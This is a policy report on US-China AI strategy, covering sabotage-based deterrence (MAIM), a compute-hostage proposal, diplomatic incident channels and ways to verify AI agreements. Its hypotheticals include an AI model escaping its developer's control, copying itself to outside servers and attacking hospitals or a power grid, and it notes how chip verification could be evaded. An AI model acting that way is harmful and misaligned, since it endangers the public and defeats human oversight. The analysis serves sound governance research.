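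A fully automated research programme is also a very late place to draw the line. If progress from there to superintelligence took days, a rival would have no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put this transition at months or years. They add that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without specifying how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid.

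The power grid example supports only part of the argument. A rival that wanted to stay safe could leave the grid alone, whereas an AI company cannot stay in business without making its models more capable. A vague threat might make a cautious government slow down, but it might also let a bold one believe it still had room to advance.

MIRI would draw the line earlier, at activities that are easier to detect, such as making advanced chips or concentrating large numbers of them in data centres. Governments would have more warning, but they would also be threatening war over activities with mostly peaceful uses, and they would lose or delay some of AI's benefits.

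### Would the other side notice in time?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, identifies four obstacles to watching a rival closely enough for MAIM to work:

- **Misleading signs.** Chips and data centres are the easiest things to monitor, but a better algorithm could matter more. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials as well as the public.
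- **Speed.** A laboratory might make and use a breakthrough before its rival's analysts had understood it.
- **Dispersion.** At least a dozen American laboratories develop advanced models, many of them at several sites, and allied countries have more.
- **Spying itself.** An agent who can report on a rival's progress can usually steal its methods too, so the rival has good reason to treat monitoring as theft.

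A government watching for a Chinese superintelligence project could mistakenly attack a stockpile of chips meant for a national cloud service, or it could miss a real project. Suppose, as an invented example, that a government considers 1,000 situations and its rival is close to superintelligence in 50 of them. Warning signs appear in 80 percent of those 50 and in 10 percent of the other 950, so the government gets 40 true alarms and 95 false ones. Any given alarm then has about a 30 percent chance of being true. If the government strikes whenever that chance is above 20 percent, it will strike at every alarm. About 70 percent of its strikes would hit a rival that was not close to superintelligence, and it would miss 10 of the 50 cases in which the rival was close.

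If better monitoring found warning signs in only 1 percent of the harmless situations, there would be about ten false alarms instead of 95, and 81 percent of alarms would be true.

Arnold worries more that each side knows the other might strike by mistake. A government that expects an attack has a reason to attack first, and its rival can work this out. Each would then become more dangerous to the other, even if neither made any progress in AI. Sarah Kreps makes a related argument in her chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long, ambiguous period before anyone has a very powerful AI, so a faster and more open race might be safer than a slow one. Miles Brundage argues in the next chapter that speed is also dangerous, because developers in a hurry neglect safety and security.

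Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM would reduce the danger because governments would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a government that cannot see whether its rival has crossed the line cannot credibly threaten to punish it, and without that threat it cannot obtain the inspections. It could threaten something unrelated to AI instead, but the rival would treat this as blackmail.

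### Could sabotage stop a determined rival?

Wildeford and Delaney expect a determined government to make its projects harder to hit. It could put data centres underground, divide training among many sites, rebuild what it lost or move the work elsewhere. Copies of a model would survive the loss of the building where it was trained. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably reached only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both down but never stopped either.

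Delay may not be enough to deter anyone. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that a government loses about as much by abandoning its project as by having a rival destroy it, so the government might as well continue and hope the sabotage fails. If success is worth 100 to the government and the project costs 10, the project is worth pursuing unless the rival has at least a 90 percent chance of stopping it.

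If the attacks would also do 50 of damage to the rest of the country, the rival would need only a 40 percent chance of stopping the project to make the project a bad bet. MIRI concludes that MAIM would probably have to rely on this wider punishment, which is much more likely to lead to war than sabotage of one project.

Hendrycks and Khoja think critics underestimate how vulnerable AI projects are. The most advanced ones need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large, hot buildings that are hard to hide underground. Many laboratories have poor security, and chipmaking depends on a few suppliers that a powerful state could cut off for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would slow it down. If a government fortified its project anyway and refused to talk, others would at least learn that its intentions were hostile.

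The possibility of hidden projects is a stronger objection to MAIM in the long run than it was in 2026, when training the best models still took enormous numbers of chips. A defender of MAIM commented on Wildeford and Delaney's essay that stealing a rival's model narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft could therefore serve some of the same purpose as sabotage, with less risk of war.

### Would a government carry out the threat?

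A country that attacks another's data centres has to expect a response. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer a risk of American domination to a risk of nuclear war, and if American leaders knew this, they could ignore China's threats. Mazarr similarly argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the basic threat is not credible without nuclear weapons.

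Small, deniable attacks are easier to carry out. Mueller points out that threats of retaliation do little to deter an attacker that expects to stay hidden, though attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage. Threats to retaliate in kind would not always work either. A country that was losing the race might be willing to sacrifice its own AI projects to destroy the leader's, since the leader would lose more.

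The RAND critique also called MAIM's threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think this description better fits the pursuit of total dominance, and that a government trying to prevent it would be defending itself. They accept that few people yet regard building a superintelligence as an act of aggression, but they expect opinion to change, noting that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930.

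China might also see no need to attack. Mueller suggests that its leaders could be content to let the Americans build superintelligence first, then copy the results and put them to better use. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, adds that many influential people in China doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence at all. They might therefore not become alarmed by an American project until it was too late to stop it.

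Delaney, who is less dismissive here than in the essay with Wildeford, estimates the odds for an American lead:

- There is a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose almost all its power if only the United States had superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60 percent chance that China would do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months.
- If both of these hold, there is a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

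Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent. They are personal judgements, and Delaney notes that the last two affect each other, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. Even so, a one-in-four chance is high enough for governments to prepare for sabotage, but too low for them to rely on it to slow a rival.

### What does a government get for holding back?

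A threat deters only if the target believes that complying will keep it safe. Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941, whose leaders started a disastrous war because they saw no acceptable future without one. Chinese leaders who expected to lose a decisive race might feel the same, so he thinks deterrence should include reassurance and rewards. These work best when the benefits continue as long as the other side behaves well.

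The United States would struggle to reassure China, because nobody could hold a dominant country to its promises. Delaney suggests that an American developer could train its AI never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. The US government might not want to restrict itself that much, and Chinese officials would need some way to check that the rule was in place.

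China would have to hold back too. Delaney expects the United States to escalate if China sabotages American projects while expanding its own. But if China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on itself in return for limits on the United States.

Supporters of MAIM and supporters of racing want opposite security measures. Delaney points out that anyone who wants MAIM to work should leave laboratories somewhat open to foreign spies and put data centres in remote places, while anyone who wants the United States to win should fortify both and promise severe retaliation. Mueller says that a country cannot maximise both protection and vulnerability.

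Mueller favours protection, arguing that spare capacity and the ability to identify attackers threaten nobody. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) builds a policy on this idea, advising the United States to make its AI industry and defences resilient enough to avoid disaster however the technology develops, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. But a rival that already believed in something like MAIM, and so relied on its ability to sabotage American projects, would see such resilience as a threat.

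### Data centres as hostages

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, uses the threat of destruction to support an agreement between the United States and China. The two countries would pause improvements in AI software around 2030 but keep building data centres. Astral Codex Ten explains that the deal has to work even if each side expects the other to cheat whenever it can. Lawfare describes the plan as an example of "scenario scrutiny", testing a policy by working out in detail how it might unfold.

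Each country would therefore give the other the means to destroy its new chips. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending them permission to run. If either country broke the agreement, the other would shut down or destroy the violator's data centres. The project calls this Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, the foreign sites would let either side end the other's AI project without bloodshed or a world war.

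Plan A addresses several of the objections to MAIM. The two governments would agree on the red line in advance, inspectors would watch for violations, and the targets would be easy to hit. But the plan creates a new danger, because compute would keep growing while the deal held. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make a runaway burst of AI self-improvement about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the burst would be 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast as without the deal, and in 2040 it would be about 600 times as fast. Progress that would have taken a year without the deal could take two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040.

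Forethought is generally sympathetic to Plan A but doubts that the threat would hold. Even a few days could be too long for inspectors to detect cheating, and the other country would then have to destroy the chips before the cheat could defend them or copy its model elsewhere. And if a third power such as Europe caught up and placed some of its data centres within China's reach, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

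Forethought's main concern is that neither country would want to carry out the threat. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China would lose its own as well. Both countries would also have to destroy each other's chip factories and robots to prevent a quick recovery, which could put most of the physical economy at stake.

Carrying out the threat would also leave China further behind. Plan A projects that in 2040 the United States would have 35 percent of the world's compute and China 20 percent. Each country would keep some older chips in storage, out of its rival's reach, and the United States would have ten times as many of these. If only the stored chips survived, China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. It would carry out the threat only if it was still convinced that the American project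 might escape control and endanger everyone.

Forethought raises the possibility of making the threat believable by having AI systems attack automatically when they detect a violation. This would make false alarms more dangerous, since nobody could intervene. Forethought leans towards having countries stop adding chips and let software improve slowly instead. They could build more data centres later if that proved safer, which would be much easier than persuading governments to destroy data centres they already had. But software leaks more easily than hardware, so secret projects could benefit.

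Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than countries with interests of their own. He also thinks exposed data centres could invite an attack. Nuclear submarines make a crisis more stable because they can survive a first strike, so their owner can wait before acting. If a rival could destroy a country's data centres at any moment, that country would be under pressure to use them before they were destroyed.

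### What governments have done with these ideas

In 2025, while the Trump administration was collecting proposals for its AI Action Plan, CAIS recommended deterrence as one of three pillars of AI policy. The other two were competitiveness and nonproliferation, which included technology to verify the location of advanced chips. The plan, released in July, recommended exploring such location checks. It also committed the United States to winning the race, whereas under MAIM no country could safely try to win.

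Plan A requires more of governments, and its political prospects are uncertain. Semafor reported early criticism from people who want faster AI development and reject the premise that superintelligence would destroy humanity. But Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, two years after the last one. Each government could use it to tell the other which projects it would find intolerable, so that neither has to learn this from an attack.

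## What can rival governments tell each other without a treaty?

Governments that cannot agree on limits can still give each other information that makes a war by mistake less likely. They can do this through what diplomats call confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as a hotline or advance notice of a test, that reduce misunderstanding without limiting capability. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, puts the US-China AI agreement of September 2026 in this category because it restrains neither country and has no means of enforcement or verification. The United States and the Soviet Union used similar measures for decades, which provides some evidence of what such measures can do.

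### The hotline and the rules at sea

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one long message from Khrushchev took almost twelve hours to reach President Kennedy. The Soviet ambassador in Washington had to hand his coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link. They chose teleprinters over telephones because a written message leaves time to think and is harder to mistranslate. Each side wrote in its own language, and the operators tested the line every hour.

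In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about twenty messages over the hotline between Washington and Moscow. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, Johnson told Moscow that the warplanes leaving an American carrier were going to help the ship. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action unless Israel stopped fighting, and Johnson sent the American fleet closer to Syria.

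A hotline also works only if the other government is willing to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with the more routine danger of confrontations between American and Soviet warships. The ships had shadowed each other through the 1960s, and some captains cut in front of opposing ships or aimed guns at them. Several ships collided. Without giving up any ships, the two navies promised not to simulate attacks, to signal their maneuvers, and to give three to five days' notice of exercises that could endanger others. They reported incidents through naval attachés, and their officers met every year to review them.

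Sean Lynn-Jones concluded in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985) that serious incidents had become much rarer since the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Relations were already improving in 1972, so the agreement may not fully explain the decline, but officers from both navies kept meeting in the early 1980s, when relations were very bad. The agreement was less useful when a confrontation was intentional and both crews understood what was happening. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea because Moscow thought they had no right to be there.

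### Small steps that invite a reply

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) that a government could begin reducing tension on its own. It would announce a series of small conciliatory steps, carry them out on schedule, and invite the rival to respond in kind, without making the next step depend on a response. Each step had to be visible, and small enough that the government would still be safe if the rival took advantage of it. If the rival did so, the government would retaliate in proportion and then resume the series.

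Kennedy tried something similar on 10 June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. The hotline agreement followed ten days later, and in August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months as a successful trial of Osgood's approach. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders, and their governments had been negotiating a test ban for years, so they might have signed the treaty anyway.

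In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons from ships and foreign bases, without asking for inspections. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar withdrawals, though he also had reasons of his own to bring such weapons home, since the Soviet Union was falling apart. The United States had renounced biological weapons just as publicly in 1969, yet the Soviet biological weapons programme grew.

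The United States could start with a modest step, such as publishing some of the methods it uses to test AI models for dangerous abilities, or giving Beijing a week's notice before an American company releases an unusually capable model. It could then see whether China did anything comparable.

### When is a disclosure believed?

A statement is persuasive only if a hostile government would have been less likely to make it. In the coordination game described earlier, A should show restraint if it sees more than a 50 percent chance that B will. Suppose A starts at 40 percent, and B then announces that it takes AI safety seriously. A government that planned to hold back might announce this 90 percent of the time, but one that planned to race might do so 80 percent of the time, because words are cheap. A's new estimate is:

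*(0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 43 percent*

A still races. Suppose B instead lets foreign engineers test an unreleased model. A government that planned to race might do this only 20 percent of the time, because the test would expose its progress. Replacing 0.8 with 0.2 in the formula gives 75 percent, so A holds back.

Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) explains how large such a gesture should be. It must be small enough that a government that wants to cooperate will risk it, but large enough that one planning to exploit its rival will not. This is a problem for Osgood's method, because a government planning to exploit its rival may also be willing to take small, safe steps to appear cooperative.

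A disclosure can also persuade even if the sender sacrifices little by making it, provided the other side can check it. Khrushchev's missile bluff worked only until the Americans could check it by satellite. Governments can test a rival's published AI models but not the ones it keeps in reserve.

Governments also have reasons to keep quiet about what they can do. Showing a secret capability can deter or impress a rival, but the rival may then find a way to counter it. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2019), Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long argue that whether to reveal a capability depends on how well the rival could respond and whether the state has other ways to do the same job. In the 1980s, for example, American officials spoke openly about hunting Soviet missile submarines in wartime but kept their best tracking methods secret.

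By this reasoning, a government that knows of an unrepaired flaw in a rival's software will hide it, because the rival could fix it in a day. It has much less to lose by revealing a giant data centre, which satellites can photograph anyway. Voluntary disclosure will therefore tend to cover things the rival could have found out for itself.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. In November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva talks with this agreement.

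The nuclear statement was easy to make, since neither government was known to want a machine to launch its missiles and neither can inspect the other's command system. It also set no limit on what AI may do before a person decides. An officer who has four minutes to approve a model's recommendation is formally in control but may have little basis for refusing.

The governments then held no formal discussions of AI risk until 2026. At the Beijing summit of 13–15 May, Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks and said they would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals.

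The talks took about four months to arrange. On 20 September Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. The Americans kept chip controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, Global Times, 2026).

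Xi visited Washington later that week, and the governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The next AI exchange was due in November.

Bessent described the plan in a speech in New York that month. The two governments would compare how they test advanced models before release and warn each other promptly of serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan involved no commitment to slow development.

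It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as upcoming. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article about what the two countries should discuss next, did the same a week later.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They expected to meet again in Miami in December.

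### Two accounts of the same agreement

The American and Chinese governments published separate texts in September, and both appear in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Their accounts of Shenzhen also differ. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives the American account, and Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives the Chinese one.

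| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Human control, as discussed in Shenzhen | Both leaders agreed that major military action must involve a human being | Xi said that AI should always remain under human control |

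The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the first difference is smaller than it looks. But according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. Beijing then published a text without it. Officials who read "SI incident" in the older sense of "super intelligence" might also expect warnings only about machines far more capable than people.

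The difference between the American and Chinese accounts of Shenzhen matters more. Bessent called the agreement on military decisions one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. Xinhua's account mentions neither that agreement nor the incident channel, and presents human control of AI as something Xi called for. Xi may well have agreed in private, but if Washington later accused China of breaking the promise, it would have only an American official's word that China had made it.

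### What the incident channel still lacks

Neither government has explained publicly which incidents call for an alert. An alert is presumably unnecessary when a chatbot gives bad medical advice and necessary when a model escapes its developer's control and attacks a power grid. Many cases fall between these, such as a model that breaks into one company's network during a test.

In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Each also promised to try to make its own weapon harmless in such an incident. This threshold was easier to define than one for AI would be, because a nuclear explosion is hard to confuse with anything else.

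It is also unclear who would staff the channel or what they would do with an alert. In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian scientific rocket and thought it might be an American missile. Norway had notified Russia of the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the operators, and President Yeltsin's aides brought him the case used to authorise a nuclear attack. The United States and the Soviet Union had set up round-the-clock centres in the late 1980s to exchange routine notices in standard formats, but Norway's notice went through diplomatic channels.

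An AI channel would need people who understand computer security and can quickly reach the companies involved. Trade officials have run the AI dialogue so far. They meet often but are not the obvious people to receive an urgent technical warning. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact before anything goes wrong.

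In October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, listed similar gaps in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It wanted the two sides to agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how soon to report them, and what happens if a country fails to report one. Penalties would go beyond a confidence-building measure, and nobody has suggested how either country would impose them.

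### Help, bluff or admission?

Suppose a model from a Chinese laboratory copies itself onto outside servers and starts breaking into American hospitals' computers. Beijing uses the channel to warn Washington. American officials could read the warning in several ways.

| Reading | What Washington would believe | Likely response | Harm if this is mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | China lost control of the model and wants to limit the damage | Block the servers and share what it finds | A deliberate attack goes unpunished |
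| Bluff | Chinese hackers did it, and the model is an excuse | Prepare to retaliate | An accident becomes a confrontation |
| Admission | Chinese models are more capable, or worse guarded, than Washington thought | Tighten chip controls and speed up | A minor accident feeds the arms race |

The first and third readings can both be correct. An honest warning about an escaped model also reveals that the model was able to escape, much as laboratories in Ding's model reveal their progress when they publish warnings.

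Before sending a warning, Beijing would weigh the harm it might cause against the risk of staying silent. Suppose that, if it stays silent, there is a 30 percent chance that American investigators will trace the break-ins to China and take them for a deliberate attack, and that the retaliation would do China 100 units of harm. The expected harm from silence is then 30 units. If a warning would remove this danger but cause 20 units of harm through embarrassment, new restrictions and lost secrets, Beijing should send it. But if Washington had punished the last such admission, Beijing might expect 40 units of harm from a warning and stay silent.

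Governments do hide accidents. The Soviet Union told other countries about the 1986 Chernobyl disaster only after a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. A two-day delay could be far too long for an AI incident.

The two governments could make honest warnings less risky to send by agreeing beforehand that an alert would not in itself justify sanctions. Under a similar rule in American aviation, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes can usually avoid a penalty. The governments could also make bluffing harder by agreeing on a standard form for alerts, with the addresses of affected servers, the times of the break-ins and samples of the code. Investigators could compare these with their own records. But the sender would also reveal information about the model, and perhaps about its own networks.

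### How much should they discuss?

aisafetychina collected the views of several Chinese experts around the May summit, none of whom spoke for the government. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University considered a sweeping agreement unrealistic and wanted narrow technical exchanges: shared terms, comparisons of safety tests, exercises based on imagined crises, and a way to report incidents. One of her reasons was that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

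Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to build on the 2024 nuclear statement. He thinks that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, and that the two countries should instead agree on specific red lines and then bring in Britain, France and Russia. In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri argues that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. Both proposals would move the talks from sharing information towards agreeing on rules, which raises the problem of checking compliance.

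Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on incidents, testing and nuclear red lines, but only on equal terms. She warned that China would not accept being "folded passively" into American systems for reviewing technology, and said security should not become a pretext for restricting open-source models. Open-source models are a likely source of dispute, because Bessent wants to keep powerful models out of criminals' hands, while several leading Chinese companies publish theirs for anyone to download.

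Other objections concern what each side might learn or gain from talking. Before the Geneva talks, American officials ruled out any technical collaboration. Their caution had a precedent. In the early 1990s China asked for help with permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The Clinton administration refused because the information could have revealed too much about American weapon designs. Some AI safety methods pose the same problem, since a good test of whether a model can help build a weapon shows the tester what such help looks like.

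In July, former American officials argued that talks with China on AI safety would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Chinese officials can also read this argument, which gives them a reason to send diplomats who know little about the technology.

Critics of diplomacy also worry that a trailing country will use talks to delay restrictions while it catches up. There is little sign of this so far. The United States announced new limits on China's access to chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead. The danger may be greater if the talks produce something one side is afraid to lose.

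Britain wants to involve more countries. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (30 November 2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would seek a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses.

A wider group would help with incidents that cross many borders, and it would partly meet Cai's demand that AI governance include poorer countries. Secrets would also be harder to keep, so governments would probably report less to twenty others than to one. Xi has called for the United States and China to coordinate on AI safety. Trump used the Shenzhen summit to oppose global rules that might hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Burnham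 may therefore find it easier to persuade the United States to share warnings than to accept independent checks.

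## Can limits on AI be verified without exposing secrets?

If the United States and China agreed to limit their largest training runs, each would want proof that the other was complying. Inspectors inside a data centre could provide it, but they might also learn how to copy a model or where to aim a missile. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this conflict between transparency and security is the main reason states so rarely agree to limit their weapons.

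### How much inspection is enough, and how much is too much?

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B promises not to arm and state A watches for cheating. If B cheats, its secret programme has a chance λ of succeeding in each period. If the programme has not yet succeeded, A has a chance τ of detecting it. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, B keeps its promise if:

*[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k*

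Here *S* is the most B can get from the deal beyond what it would get if the deal collapsed, *G* is B's gain from having the new weapons, and *k* is the cost of the programme. The left-hand side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, since the deal ends if A detects the programme or the weapons appear.

Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 1. If the programme has a 10 percent chance of success per period, A needs at least a 22 percent chance of detecting it. If better technology doubles the chance of success to 20 percent, A needs at least a 63 percent chance of detecting it.

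More intrusive inspections raise τ, but they also reveal B's weaknesses to A. Beyond some point, A would gain more by attacking B or out-arming it than by keeping the deal, so B will not let inspectors go that far. If B can safely allow only a 50 percent chance of detection, a deal is possible in the first case but not in the second.

Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing of military value, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could allow enough scrutiny to make cheating not worthwhile. This is why much of the research on verifying AI agreements is about protecting secrets.

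Iraq obstructed UN inspectors in the 1990s even after it had given up its banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow him. Between the world wars, France wanted inspectors to check limits on armies, but Britain refused because inspectors would have seen how weak its forces were. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count without anyone's permission.

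Some earlier scholars blamed domestic politics for the rarity of arms control agreements, since hawks often attack treaties as impossible to verify. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can say this only because governments refuse the inspections that would prove the hawks wrong.

### Where AI fits among other technologies

Almost every military technology has civilian uses, but some are much easier to limit than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) sorts 24 technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armies and businesses use them.

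| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: several treaties | Warships, tanks: treaties with few or no inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: treaties with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, spacecraft since 1970: almost no treaties |

The same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, so nuclear treaties need inspectors. States accept them because an inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about the country's tanks or ships. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspections for industrial espionage, but they also saw that inspections could convince Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

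Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand cell the "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons are an example. American and Soviet negotiators tried several times to ban them during the Cold War. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it, so only close inspection could have shown what it was for. Satellites had also become so important to both armed forces that neither government wanted the other to examine them.

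AI seems to belong in the dead zone too. The difference between a military model and a commercial one may lie deep in the code, and both armies and businesses are adopting AI for all kinds of work. But the military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier to tell apart. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, and talks on a missile freeze failed over inspections. Both superpowers later put their missiles in silos to protect them. This also made the missiles easy to tell from space rockets, so the SALT talks could do without inspectors.

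The evidence for this scheme is limited. Only five technologies fell in the dead zone, and the researchers who proposed the theory also classified the technologies.

### What would a verifier have to check?

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into four tasks. The verifier, meaning whichever government or agency does the checking, has to confirm that:

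- developers describe their work truthfully;
- the work they describe obeys the rules;
- declared data centres do no other large jobs;
- nobody has a large hidden data centre.

They consider only jobs that occupy thousands of advanced chips for months. This spares universities and small companies, but leaves smaller projects unchecked.

*How to Catch a GPU* compared eight proposals, including this one, two from MIRI, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They rely on mostly the same methods. The Oxford report, for example, combines chip tracking, inspectors, monitoring devices and whistleblowers. The proposals focus more on controlling known data centres than on finding hidden ones.

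| Method | What it catches | What it misses | What it reveals | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and location checks | Chips that leave their registered site | Chips that were never registered; what any chip is doing | Where the data centres are | Registers could start soon; location checks need secure chips |
| Inspections of declared data centres | Missing chips and hidden rooms | Other sites; what the chips are computing | Building plans and chip numbers | Nuclear inspectors already use similar methods |
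| Re-running part of a training run | False accounts of the run | Runs that nobody declared | Very little, if a sealed cluster does the checking | In development |
| Security features on chips | Almost any forbidden job | Jobs on hacked or older chips | Very little, if the encryption holds | Basic versions exist, but hackers could probably defeat them |
| Network taps and power meters | Undeclared jobs at a known site | Small jobs and hidden sites | Possibly the model itself, without safeguards | In development |
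| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Small, loyal teams | Whatever staff mention | Could start soon |

### Tracking chips and inspecting data centres

A register would track each advanced chip from the factory to the data centre to the scrapyard. Tracking is easier because few companies can make such chips. Only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that governments could already track new chips, and could halt production if tracking failed. China also makes AI chips at home, so it would have to let inspectors into its factories.

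Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a country had secretly moved 1 percent of its registered chips, a random check of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing.

A location check times how long a chip takes to reply to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within five milliseconds of the request can be at most 500 kilometres away. Someone who extracted the key could answer from another machine, and a chip that is offline cannot answer.

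Chips that companies bought before the register began are a bigger problem. Owners would have to declare them, and about a million chips might remain unaccounted for.

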